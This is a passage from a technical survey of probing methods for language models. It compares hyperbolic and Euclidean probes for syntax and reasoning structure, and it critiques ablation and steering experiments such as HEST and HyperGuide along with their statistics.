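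Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a different kind of control that keeps the informative activations and replaces the labels. For a part-of-speech probe, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing the tags. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

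For dependency links, their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. On the first layer of ELMo, a simple probe that multiplies the two words' vectors through one matrix was right 89.0 per cent of the time on real links and 82.4 per cent on the control. A small neural network scored 92.3 per cent on real links but 93.0 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Its gain of 3.3 points on real links is about as large as the Poincaré probe's, and it came with a much greater ability to memorize. Chen and colleagues ran no such control, so it is unknown whether the same is true of the Poincaré probe's gain.

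These control tasks don't carry over directly to structural probes, because random attachments for each word don't form a tree. One could instead train the probe on trees taken from other sentences of the same length. However, a high control score doesn't always count against a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe built from a pretrained language model that got 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, although other tests suggested that it was more selective than competing probes.

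Researchers still use the method, adapting it to the shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone could predict the real labels. For syntax, the obvious shortcut is how many words separate a pair of words in the sentence.

### A kernel probe that keeps the flat ordering

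White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested nonlinearity without hyperbolic space. A kernel κ measures how similar two activations are after the linear map B, and it defines a distance through

d(i, j)² = κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ).

The number of parameters stays the same. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls off like a Gaussian, this becomes

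d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

On a multilingual version of BERT, this probe recovered more links than the linear one in all six languages tested. The gain ranged from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil, and in English the score rose from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the RBF result. The RBF distance always increases with the flat distance ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖, so both rank word pairs in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so using the RBF probe's learned matrix B in an ordinary flat probe gives exactly the same trees and the same score. A linear map was therefore sufficient, and the kernel only helped training find a better one.

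White and colleagues' account of the kernel fits this explanation. The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, so the probe can't match the long distances in a tree and mainly captures whether words are close neighbours, which the link score measures. The RBF probe's distances correlated less well with tree distances than the linear probe's did in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of the distances, so they could in principle reveal nonlinear syntax. But the polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language.

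This matters for the Poincaré probe because the RBF kernel's gain in English is larger than the Poincaré probe's gain on BERT-base. The models and datasets differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a flat probe with a better loss might still recover as many links as the Poincaré probe. That would cast doubt even on the claim that BERT encodes some syntax nonlinearly. Chen and colleagues' nonlinear flat probes don't rule this out, since they too may only have made a good solution easier to find.

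Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce White and colleagues' probes because they found the description of the distance unclear, so they designed their own versions. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe recovered 69.7 per cent of links and the linear probe 66.7, while on BERT-large the figures were 60.8 and 60.1. As printed, their RBF formula reduces each word to a single number, so it is unclear exactly what they tested.

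### Nonsense sentences

A probe that finds the right tree may be using the meanings of the words. In *The dog ate the bone*, for example, a probe could link *dog* and *bone* to *ate* because these words often occur together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing many of the words in English test sentences with made-up ones, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The replacements kept the grammatical forms, so each sentence kept the same tree.

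They trained two flat probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense sentences. The perceptron probe computes the same function as the structural probe but trains directly for the correct spanning tree. It recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones, on average across large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For BERT, it still beat the best baseline on nonsense sentences by 20.4 points.

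The structural probe was less robust. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that predicts the same typical tree for every sentence of a given length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, below the 0.584 scored by simply linking each word to the next.

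Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the networks lack syntax, since the probes, which were trained only on meaningful sentences, might be at fault. They argue that the usual scores reflect meaning as well as grammar. This applies to Chen and colleagues' scores too, because they tested on ordinary newspaper English. A more flexible probe could pick up more cues from meaning as well as more syntax, and running the Poincaré probe on the nonsense sentences would help show which it picks up.

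### Syntax probes on newer models

Researchers have since moved on from BERT to larger models but have mostly kept the Euclidean probe. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applies it layer by layer to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses Hewitt and Manning's squared distance with 64 dimensions. Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison on a language model from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for the Poincaré probe still comes from BERT and ELMo.

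The main extension of the structural probe, the polar probe, is also linear. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduces this probe, which uses both the distance and the direction between two projected words to represent the type and direction of a link. Distances alone can't show which of two linked words is the parent, in either Euclidean or hyperbolic geometry. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the probe from grammar to meaning.

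*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examines where the structural and polar probes fail, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Both probes found far more links than the raw activations did, but accuracy fell as words got further apart in the sentence and deeper in the tree. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, a distance of three words lowered the share of correct subject–verb links by 40 percentage points. At a tree depth of 10, the probes were hardly better than the raw activations.

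These results complicate Chen and colleagues' interpretation that their gains on long sentences reflect sensitivity to deep syntax, because long sentences have both deeper trees and longer links. Diego-Simón and colleagues separated depth from link length with sentences such as *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*. The innermost subject and verb, *fox* and *protects*, are the deepest pair but are next to each other. Accuracy was higher for the inner pairs than for the outer ones, so distance in the sentence mattered more than depth.

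If the Poincaré probe's advantage comes from depth, it should be largest on the inner pairs. An advantage that is largest on the outer pairs would mean the probe is mainly better at long links. Diego-Simón and colleagues list non-Euclidean probes as a promising direction but didn't test any.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found a similar effect of word distance with the flat probe on BERT, GPT-2 and three other models. They scored 42 grammatical relations separately. For BERT, three factors could explain 74 per cent of the variation between relations: how far apart the linked words usually are, how much that distance varies and how diverse the parent words are. Relations with more diverse parents had lower scores, which suggests that what the probe recovers depends on particular words as well as abstract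 grammar.

A single score for all links can therefore hide what has improved. A fair test of the Poincaré probe would compare it with a nonlinear Euclidean probe on links of the same type and length. Even a clear advantage would show only that the trees can be recovered with the probe. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that nobody has yet proved that the models use the syntax that structural probes detect.

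## Reasoning probes and interventions on the structure they find

The Poincaré probe outperformed flat probes on BERT by only a few percentage points, and adding a nonlinearity to the flat probes eliminated the difference. The largest reported advantage for a hyperbolic probe is on a model trained to reason, where the flat probe appears to fail completely.

### A flat probe that fails at the last layer

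*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (Raj, 2026) compared two language models built on the same Qwen2.5 base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had extra training on written-out chains of reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had ordinary training to follow instructions. The test data were 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, a set of templated logic puzzles. Each puzzle takes one to five inferences, each leading straight to the next.

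Raj's own account of the experiment, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, describes the probes. They map activations to five dimensions, either in flat space or in a Poincaré ball of curvature −0.5, and training makes the distances match differences in reasoning depth by minimizing

loss = Σ (d_predicted − d_true)² / Σ d_true².

The table gives the results at the last layer. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted distances are in exactly the right order.

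| Model | Rank correlation, flat | Rank correlation, hyperbolic | Average distance error, flat | Average distance error, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.139 | 0.104 |

In the DeepSeek model, the flat probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21. It then dropped to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and collapsed at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout.

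These targets contain no branches. Depths 1 to 5 form a straight line, which fits exactly in both geometries, so the usual argument that trees need more room than flat space offers doesn't apply. Raj makes the same observation and concludes that the advantage "has to come from the representation structure itself". (Raj also cites delta-hyperbolicity values of 0.07 to 0.20 for language-model embeddings as a sign of tree structure, but Gaussian noise can score below 0.09.)

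Raj attributes this to compression. Between layers 25 and 27 of the DeepSeek model, the average length of the activations fell from 1,333 to 782, and their effective number of directions fell from 45.5 to 25.8. In Qwen, the effective number of directions fell less, to 43.1. Raj suggests that when activations occupy fewer directions, flat distances distinguish them less well, but hyperbolic space still has room to keep them apart.

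But encoding depth takes only one direction, far fewer than 25.8. The hyperbolic probe also received the same compressed activations, so the information about depth must have survived the compression. A flat probe might copy the hyperbolic solution if that solution applies a linear map before the exponential map, as in the Poincaré probe, and the linear map places the five depths along a line through the centre. The exponential map exactly doubles distances along such a line, so a flat probe with twice the same linear map would predict the same distances. The flat probe's score of 0.488 would then mean that training had failed to find this solution.

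The advantage attributed to the representation may also come from differences between the probes other than curvature. Raj used spectral normalization, which limits how much a linear map can stretch any vector, and Maximum Distance Rescaling, which keeps points within a set distance of the centre. Rescaling could compensate for a sudden change in activation length, while a flat probe without it might produce distances far too large for targets of a few steps. The dip at layer 23 and the partial recovery at layer 25 also look more like unreliable training than a gradual change in geometry.

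This rival explanation also has problems. The flat probe did well at layer 25, even though the activations were longer there than at layer 27. Variation in length between inputs also seems too small to matter. Raj reports a variance of 124.4 at the last layer, which is a standard deviation of about 11, or 1.4 per cent of the average length.

One could test the explanations by lowering the curvature parameter c from 0.5 towards zero, with several random starts, while keeping the rest of the hyperbolic probe, including the rescaling, unchanged. If the score stayed near 0.967, curvature would not be the cause. A ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) from activations to depth would take less compute, and would be enough to find depth if it is encoded along a straight line.

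The choice of tokens matters as much as the geometry. In another experiment at the last layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as *so*, *therefore* and *wait*, 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. This range is wider than the gap between the two geometries in the main comparison. At layers 19, 23 and 25, the probe scored lower on the selected words than on the average over all tokens. Raj also loaded both models at 4-bit precision, which may have altered the activations.

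Longer chains of inference also usually take more words. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don’t Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that the length of the generated text strongly affects the path of a model's hidden states on programming, mathematics and logic problems. Raj's probes might therefore recover depth partly from length. That would help the probes in both geometries, so it wouldn't explain the gap between them, but it would mean that neither had found the structure of an argument.

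### Tree distances in ten flat dimensions

Dawes and colleagues used trees that branch, and their flat probes recovered much of the structure. Each prompt contained a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven randomly numbered nodes. The model had to write the shortest path from one node to another, or from one node to a second and then to a third. The main dataset had 500 problems of each kind.

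The researchers recorded the activation at each node number in the model's final answer and reduced these activations to ten principal components, which held about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. They then trained a matrix B so that the distance ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ matched the number of steps between nodes i and j. Unlike Hewitt and Manning, they didn't square this distance. They predicted depth with ridge regression, which gives a single direction.

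On held-out problems, the typical error in distance was about 0.6 steps for a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 1.1 steps for one with 1.5 billion. Both probes beat versions scored against shuffled tree nodes, and probes trained on five separate subsets of the data found similar directions. The depth probe was much weaker than the distance probe. Even on the small trees, its best correlation with true depth was between 0.37 and 0.42 in the reasoning models, so its drop to between 0.2 and 0.3 on deeper trees was smaller than it seems.

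Dawes and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for a stable reference to the root. A simpler explanation is that the distance probe might be measuring how far apart two nodes are in the written answer. In the seven-word tree, the path from *dog* to *owl* is *dog*, *mammal*, *animal*, *bird*, *owl*. *Dog* and *bird* are three places apart in this list and also three steps apart in the tree. The two distances match for every pair of nodes on a shortest path in any tree. Depth does not track position in the list this way, because it runs 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 along this path.

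If the distance probe reads positions, that would also explain why it did better on problems that the model had solved. When the model writes a wrong path, neighbouring nodes in the answer may not be neighbours in the tree, so the probe can't rely on position to estimate tree distance. Shuffling the nodes doesn't rule out this explanation, because it also breaks the link between position and tree distance.

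Routes through three nodes can help test whether the activations reflect distance in the tree or only position in the answer. For a route from *dog* to *whale* to *owl*, the model writes *dog*, *mammal*, *whale*, *mammal*, *animal*, *bird*, *owl*. *Dog* and the second *mammal* are three places apart in the answer but only one step apart in the tree. Dawes and colleagues plot several such routes, chosen for their quality, in which the activations appear to follow the tree. A score computed only on pairs whose distances in the answer and the tree differ would be more convincing.

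They also tested the probes on written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used another language model to label which earlier steps each step depended on, then used the probes to predict distance and depth in the resulting graph. The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in a chat model of the same size. Depth was easier to recover than distance, the reverse of the result on trees. Position could explain this too, since steps that depend on many others tend to come late in a solution.

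The GSM8K graphs aren't generally trees. *From Chains to DAGs* (2026), which extends the structural probe to such graphs, notes that several premises can jointly support one conclusion and that lines of reasoning can branch and later merge. If two steps follow from the same premise and together support a conclusion, the four items form a loop. Splitting the items into two pairs and adding the path lengths within the pairs gives 4, 2 or 2, depending on the split. The loop's delta-hyperbolicity is therefore 1, and no tree can reproduce its distances exactly. This makes hyperbolic space a less obvious choice for reasoning of this kind.

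Dawes and colleagues note that hyperbolic probes need longer training and are more sensitive to their settings, but they report no scores for these probes. Their results show that a flat probe can recover distances in small trees, but they do not show whether a hyperbolic probe would do better.

### What ablation and steering test

A probe can recover structure that the network doesn't use. Ablation tests for this by removing the directions the probe found and measuring the change in accuracy. If accuracy falls, the network used something in those directions, but it may not be the tree, because the same directions may also carry position, topic or the format of the answer.

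Steering moves an activation along a direction instead of deleting that direction. To test whether the activations contain a tree, the experimenter has to predict a change that depends on the tree. For example, suppose a model is tracing the path from *dog* to *owl* and has just written *mammal*. Moving its activation to where *bird* would be should make the model write *owl* next, skipping *animal*. Sakata and colleagues tried similar edits using their maps from child to parent, but these seldom changed the answer. An edit that only raises accuracy shows that the direction is useful, but not that the activations contain a tree.

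### Removing the probe's directions

Dawes and colleagues combined the five dimensions of the distance probe with the depth direction, which gave six directions in all. They removed these from the activations x of one layer, at every step of generation, by computing

x_ablated = (I − P)x,

where P projects onto the six directions. They then asked the model again for the paths it had originally found correctly.

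In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy fell about as much as it did after removing the six largest principal components of the activations over the whole written reasoning. Removing the six largest components of the activations at the node numbers lowered accuracy slightly more, even though those components were chosen without tree labels.

Six random directions are a weak control here. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, they account for about 0.1 per cent of the variance on average, whereas the probe's six directions lie within ten components that account for about 90 per cent. Removing the probe's directions probably changes the activations far more, so we should expect it to do more damage even if the tree is irrelevant. A fairer control would remove six random directions from the same ten components.

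Another of their results suggests that variance matters. When they kept more principal components, up to 50, the probes recovered the tree better, but removing the probes' directions affected the model's output less. If the damage came mainly from losing the tree, removing the better probes' directions should have done more damage.

The GSM8K test again included only problems that the model had originally solved. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after each ablation.

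| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Distance and depth | 4.40 | 39.02 |

For the reasoning model, the percentages correspond to 20 of 364 problems lost when the distance directions were removed and 10 lost when random directions were removed. The model lost fewer problems when distance and depth were removed together than when distance was removed alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. The gap is much larger in the chat model, which lost 103 of 305 problems without the distance directions and 19 without the random ones.

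Dawes and colleagues think the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated in a few directions, because its solutions were shorter, its original accuracy was lower and random ablation hurt it more. They don't conclude that the model represents hierarchy more strongly.

They also tested the reasoning model on 82 questions about common ancestors from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. Removing the probe's directions made 16 of the 33 correct answers wrong and corrected 16 of the 49 wrong ones, so accuracy stayed at 40.24 per cent. Random ablation made 9 correct answers wrong and corrected 11 wrong ones. The probe's directions clearly affected the answers, but removing them did not make the model worse at the task overall.

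### Steering towards confident states

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, trained a Poincaré probe on a different property, the model's uncertainty about its next token. They measured this by the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely. Their method, HEST, edits activations only where the entropy exceeds a threshold, which happened at a median of 0.8 to 3.0 per cent of the tokens in a solution.

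The probe is based on the idea that reasoning is hierarchical. A partial solution can continue in many ways, and earlier work suggests that it tends to branch at a few uncertain tokens. But the probe's training doesn't use a tree. A small neural network maps each activation to 128 numbers, and the exponential map places them in the ball. One part of the loss puts confident states below hesitant ones on a scale the researchers call a readout. The other keeps tokens from the same passage closer together than tokens from different problems.

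They trained a separate probe for each of two readouts. The radius readout is the distance from the centre. The Busemann readout is the function that HoroPCA uses as a coordinate, measured towards a learned point on the edge.

To test the probes, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of held-out states whose entropies differed by more than 0.3 and counted how often each readout ordered them correctly. The Busemann readout was right for 85 to 90 per cent of pairs and the radius readout for 82 to 89 per cent. Over all held-out states, the rank correlation with entropy was 0.44 to 0.75 for the Busemann readout and 0.38 to 0.71 for the radius readout. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same held-out problems to choose when to stop training.

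In the radius probe, distance from the centre represents uncertainty, so confident states tend to lie closer to the centre than hesitant ones. Readers could easily mistake a plot of these states for a tree with its root at the centre, but a token near the edge isn't deeper in an argument or more specific in meaning. The space is clearly curved where the states lie, since about 90 per cent of them have a dimensionless radius between 0.8 and 2.3, far larger than the radii in the hyperbolic vision-language models.

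HEST steers the model by moving a hesitant state a fixed hyperbolic distance t in the direction that lowers the readout fastest. With the Busemann readout, this lowers the value by exactly √c · t wherever the state starts. HEST then searches for a small change to the original activation that would put the probe's output at the new point, and the model generates its next token from the edited activation.

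In one problem, a diagram showed a triangle RST with its right angle at S. Without HEST, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct wrote that the right angle was at T and gave the wrong answer. With HEST, it put the right angle at S and reached the correct answer, although it mixed up two sides on the way. In most of the other problems that HEST corrected, the first change in the text was only a change of wording.

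### How certain the gains are

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The unsteered models always chose their most likely token. For each setting, they trained three Busemann probes with different random seeds, and they chose the step length on separate problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across probes, and how many answers the three probes together changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

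| Model and test | Unsteered | HEST | Change | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 74.20 | 74.67 ± 0.31 | +0.47 | 28 / 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 84.84 | 85.01 ± 0.31 | +0.17 | 83 / 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.80 | 51.87 ± 0.12 | +1.07 | 52 / 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 84.61 | 84.69 ± 0.42 | +0.08 | 50 / 47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 84.00 | 85.07 ± 0.42 | +1.07 | 33 / 17 |
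| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 95.38 | 95.55 ± 0.16 | +0.17 | 27 / 20 |

The standard deviations measure how much the result varies across seeds, but not how much it might vary across problems. One percentage point on MATH-500 is only five problems. For the probe used to choose the step length, none of the six gains is individually statistically significant (p-values from 0.34 to 0.63). When the results from all six settings are pooled, that probe corrected 93 wrong answers and made 64 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025).

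The strongest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of the smallest model, with one probe, on all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. Accuracy rose from 75.82 to 76.78 per cent, as 134 answers changed from wrong to right and 86 from right to wrong (p = 0.0015). The result is nearly as strong without the problems that are also in MATH-500 (p = 0.0026).

The direction of the edit seems to matter. Across the six settings, steering the opposite way corrected 69 answers and made 91 correct answers wrong, while random directions made almost no difference on average. A fixed vector from the average hesitant state to the average confident one lowered accuracy slightly, even though it reduced entropy more often than HEST did. Greater confidence alone therefore does not explain the gain.

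None of these results depends on the activations having a tree structure. HEST would work equally well on activations with no hierarchy if the probe had found a useful correction for close decisions between tokens.

### Whether the useful direction needs curvature

Zhang and colleagues also trained a flat version of the probe by taking the curvature to zero. They used the same network, data and losses, and matched its typical edit size to HEST's. The flat probe changed accuracy by −0.53 to +0.20 percentage points across individual settings, averaging −0.21. The HEST probe they compared it with gained 0.64 on average, and the three HEST probes together gained 0.50.

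Comparing the HEST probe with its flat version gives better evidence for hyperbolic geometry than comparing it with an ordinary linear probe would, because both versions contain the same nonlinear network. The difference is still uncertain. In total, the HEST probe corrected 29 more answers than it made wrong, while the flat probe made 12 more answers wrong than it corrected. If the two results vary independently, this gap of 41 problems is about 2.3 standard deviations. Averaging over the three HEST probes reduces the gap to about 31 problems, and the flat probe had only one run per setting.

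HEST also had a small advantage in tuning. The researchers chose its step length for accuracy on practice problems, then gave the flat probe a step length that produced edits of the same size, which may not be the best size for that probe. They don't report how well the flat probe orders states by entropy, so it might have learned a worse ordering, or an equally good one whose direction was less useful for steering.

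Removing the curvature also changes the readout. The Busemann function becomes linear, so its steepest direction is the same everywhere in the probe's output space, whereas in the ball it varies from state to state. Testing a flat probe with a readout whose steepest direction also varies, such as distance from a learned point, would show whether that variation is enough without hyperbolic distance.

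The full MATH test set would suit this comparison best because it is large enough to detect a gain of one percentage point, but Zhang and colleagues ran only HEST and the unsteered model on it.

The results of their other tests are less consistent. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems, the Busemann readout did no better than the unsteered model at any of four step lengths, while the radius readout gained up to 1.22 points. On MATH-500, the radius readout gained 1.00 point at one step length and lost 0.80 at another. Each of these runs used one probe, so it's hard to tell a real difference between readouts from chance.

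### Search-tree distances in HyperGuide

The losses in HEST follow those of HyperGuide, a method that does train on trees. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperGuide*, treat a partly written solution as a node and each possible next step as a branch. Two continuations that share their first steps and then diverge are on different branches. If one state comes two steps after the split and another comes three steps after it, they are five steps apart in the tree. (An earlier version of the method used distances to a solution instead.)

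A small neural network, called the encoder, maps each hidden state of a frozen language model to a point in a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball. Training penalizes the encoder if it doesn't place states deeper in the tree sufficiently farther from the starting problem than shallower ones. It also penalizes the encoder for placing states that are close in the tree far apart in the ball, relative to other states. Liu and colleagues tested the encoder on MATH-500 problems it had not seen, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the encoder ordered correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

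| Encoder | Depth | Tree distance, all states | Tree distance, across branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 94.5 | 88.7 | 82.1 |
| Flat | 87.3 | 78.2 | 69.8 |

The hyperbolic encoder clearly performs better, but the limits of flat space don't explain such a large gap. A flat encoder can represent depth along a single direction. Coenen and colleagues' flat layout would also rank all distances correctly for any tree with up to 65 nodes, because its squared distances equal the tree distances and squaring preserves their order. A large search tree can have more nodes than that, but its size doesn't explain why the flat encoder failed to track depth among the deepest states. Poorly suited training settings are a possible cause, since Liu and colleagues changed only the geometry. The results in the table also come from a single random seed.

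Step counts could account for part of both scores. If two branches split at the original problem, the first step of one branch is two steps from the first step of the other and four steps from the other's third step. An encoder could order these distances correctly from the number of steps alone, without representing which states belong together. A baseline that uses only each state's step number would show how much the encoder adds.

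HyperGuide's second stage turns the geometry into advice for the language model. For each possible next step, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from the frozen model and estimated the remaining cost as

cost = (1/32) Σ (number of steps if the continuation succeeds, or a fixed penalty if it fails).

With a penalty of 13, for example, 24 five-step successes and eight failures would give a cost of 7. Another small network learns to predict the direction in the ball that leads to the lowest-cost next step. HyperGuide converts this direction into a virtual token, a vector inserted into the model's input after each step, and trains an adapter so the model can use it.

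HyperGuide scored 77.5 ± 1.4 per cent on MATH-500 over three seeds, and its flat version scored 74.4 ± 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 24.4 ± 0.7 and 20.0 ± 1.8. These gaps are about 2.6 and 3.9 times their standard errors. This is fairly good evidence for the hyperbolic version, although three seeds allow only a rough estimate.

Much of the improvement doesn't depend on geometry. The original model scored 70.0 per cent on MATH-500 with examples in the prompt but no extra training. An adapter trained directly on preferences between reasoning steps, without an encoder or a virtual token, scored 74.8 per cent in a single run. The flat version of HyperGuide scored the same, so its encoder seems to have added nothing beyond the effect of training on the preferences.

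Liu and colleagues also changed the virtual token in the finished model. The table's last column gives the percentage of pairs of possible next steps in which the token moved the model's preference towards the one that required less work.

| Virtual token | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Preference moved towards the cheaper step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by HyperGuide | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| None | 70.2 | – |
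| Taken from another problem | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Direction reversed | 65.2 | 34.4 |

These effects are much larger than HEST's, and the token from another problem is a good control because it resembles a normal token but contains the wrong guidance. The results make it very likely that the model uses the specific direction in the token. They don't show that the original model used such directions, because HyperGuide trained the model to use them. The token also doesn't specify a place in the tree. It points towards steps that tend to lead to short, correct solutions, and a model could follow that guidance without representing which other solutions share the same beginning.
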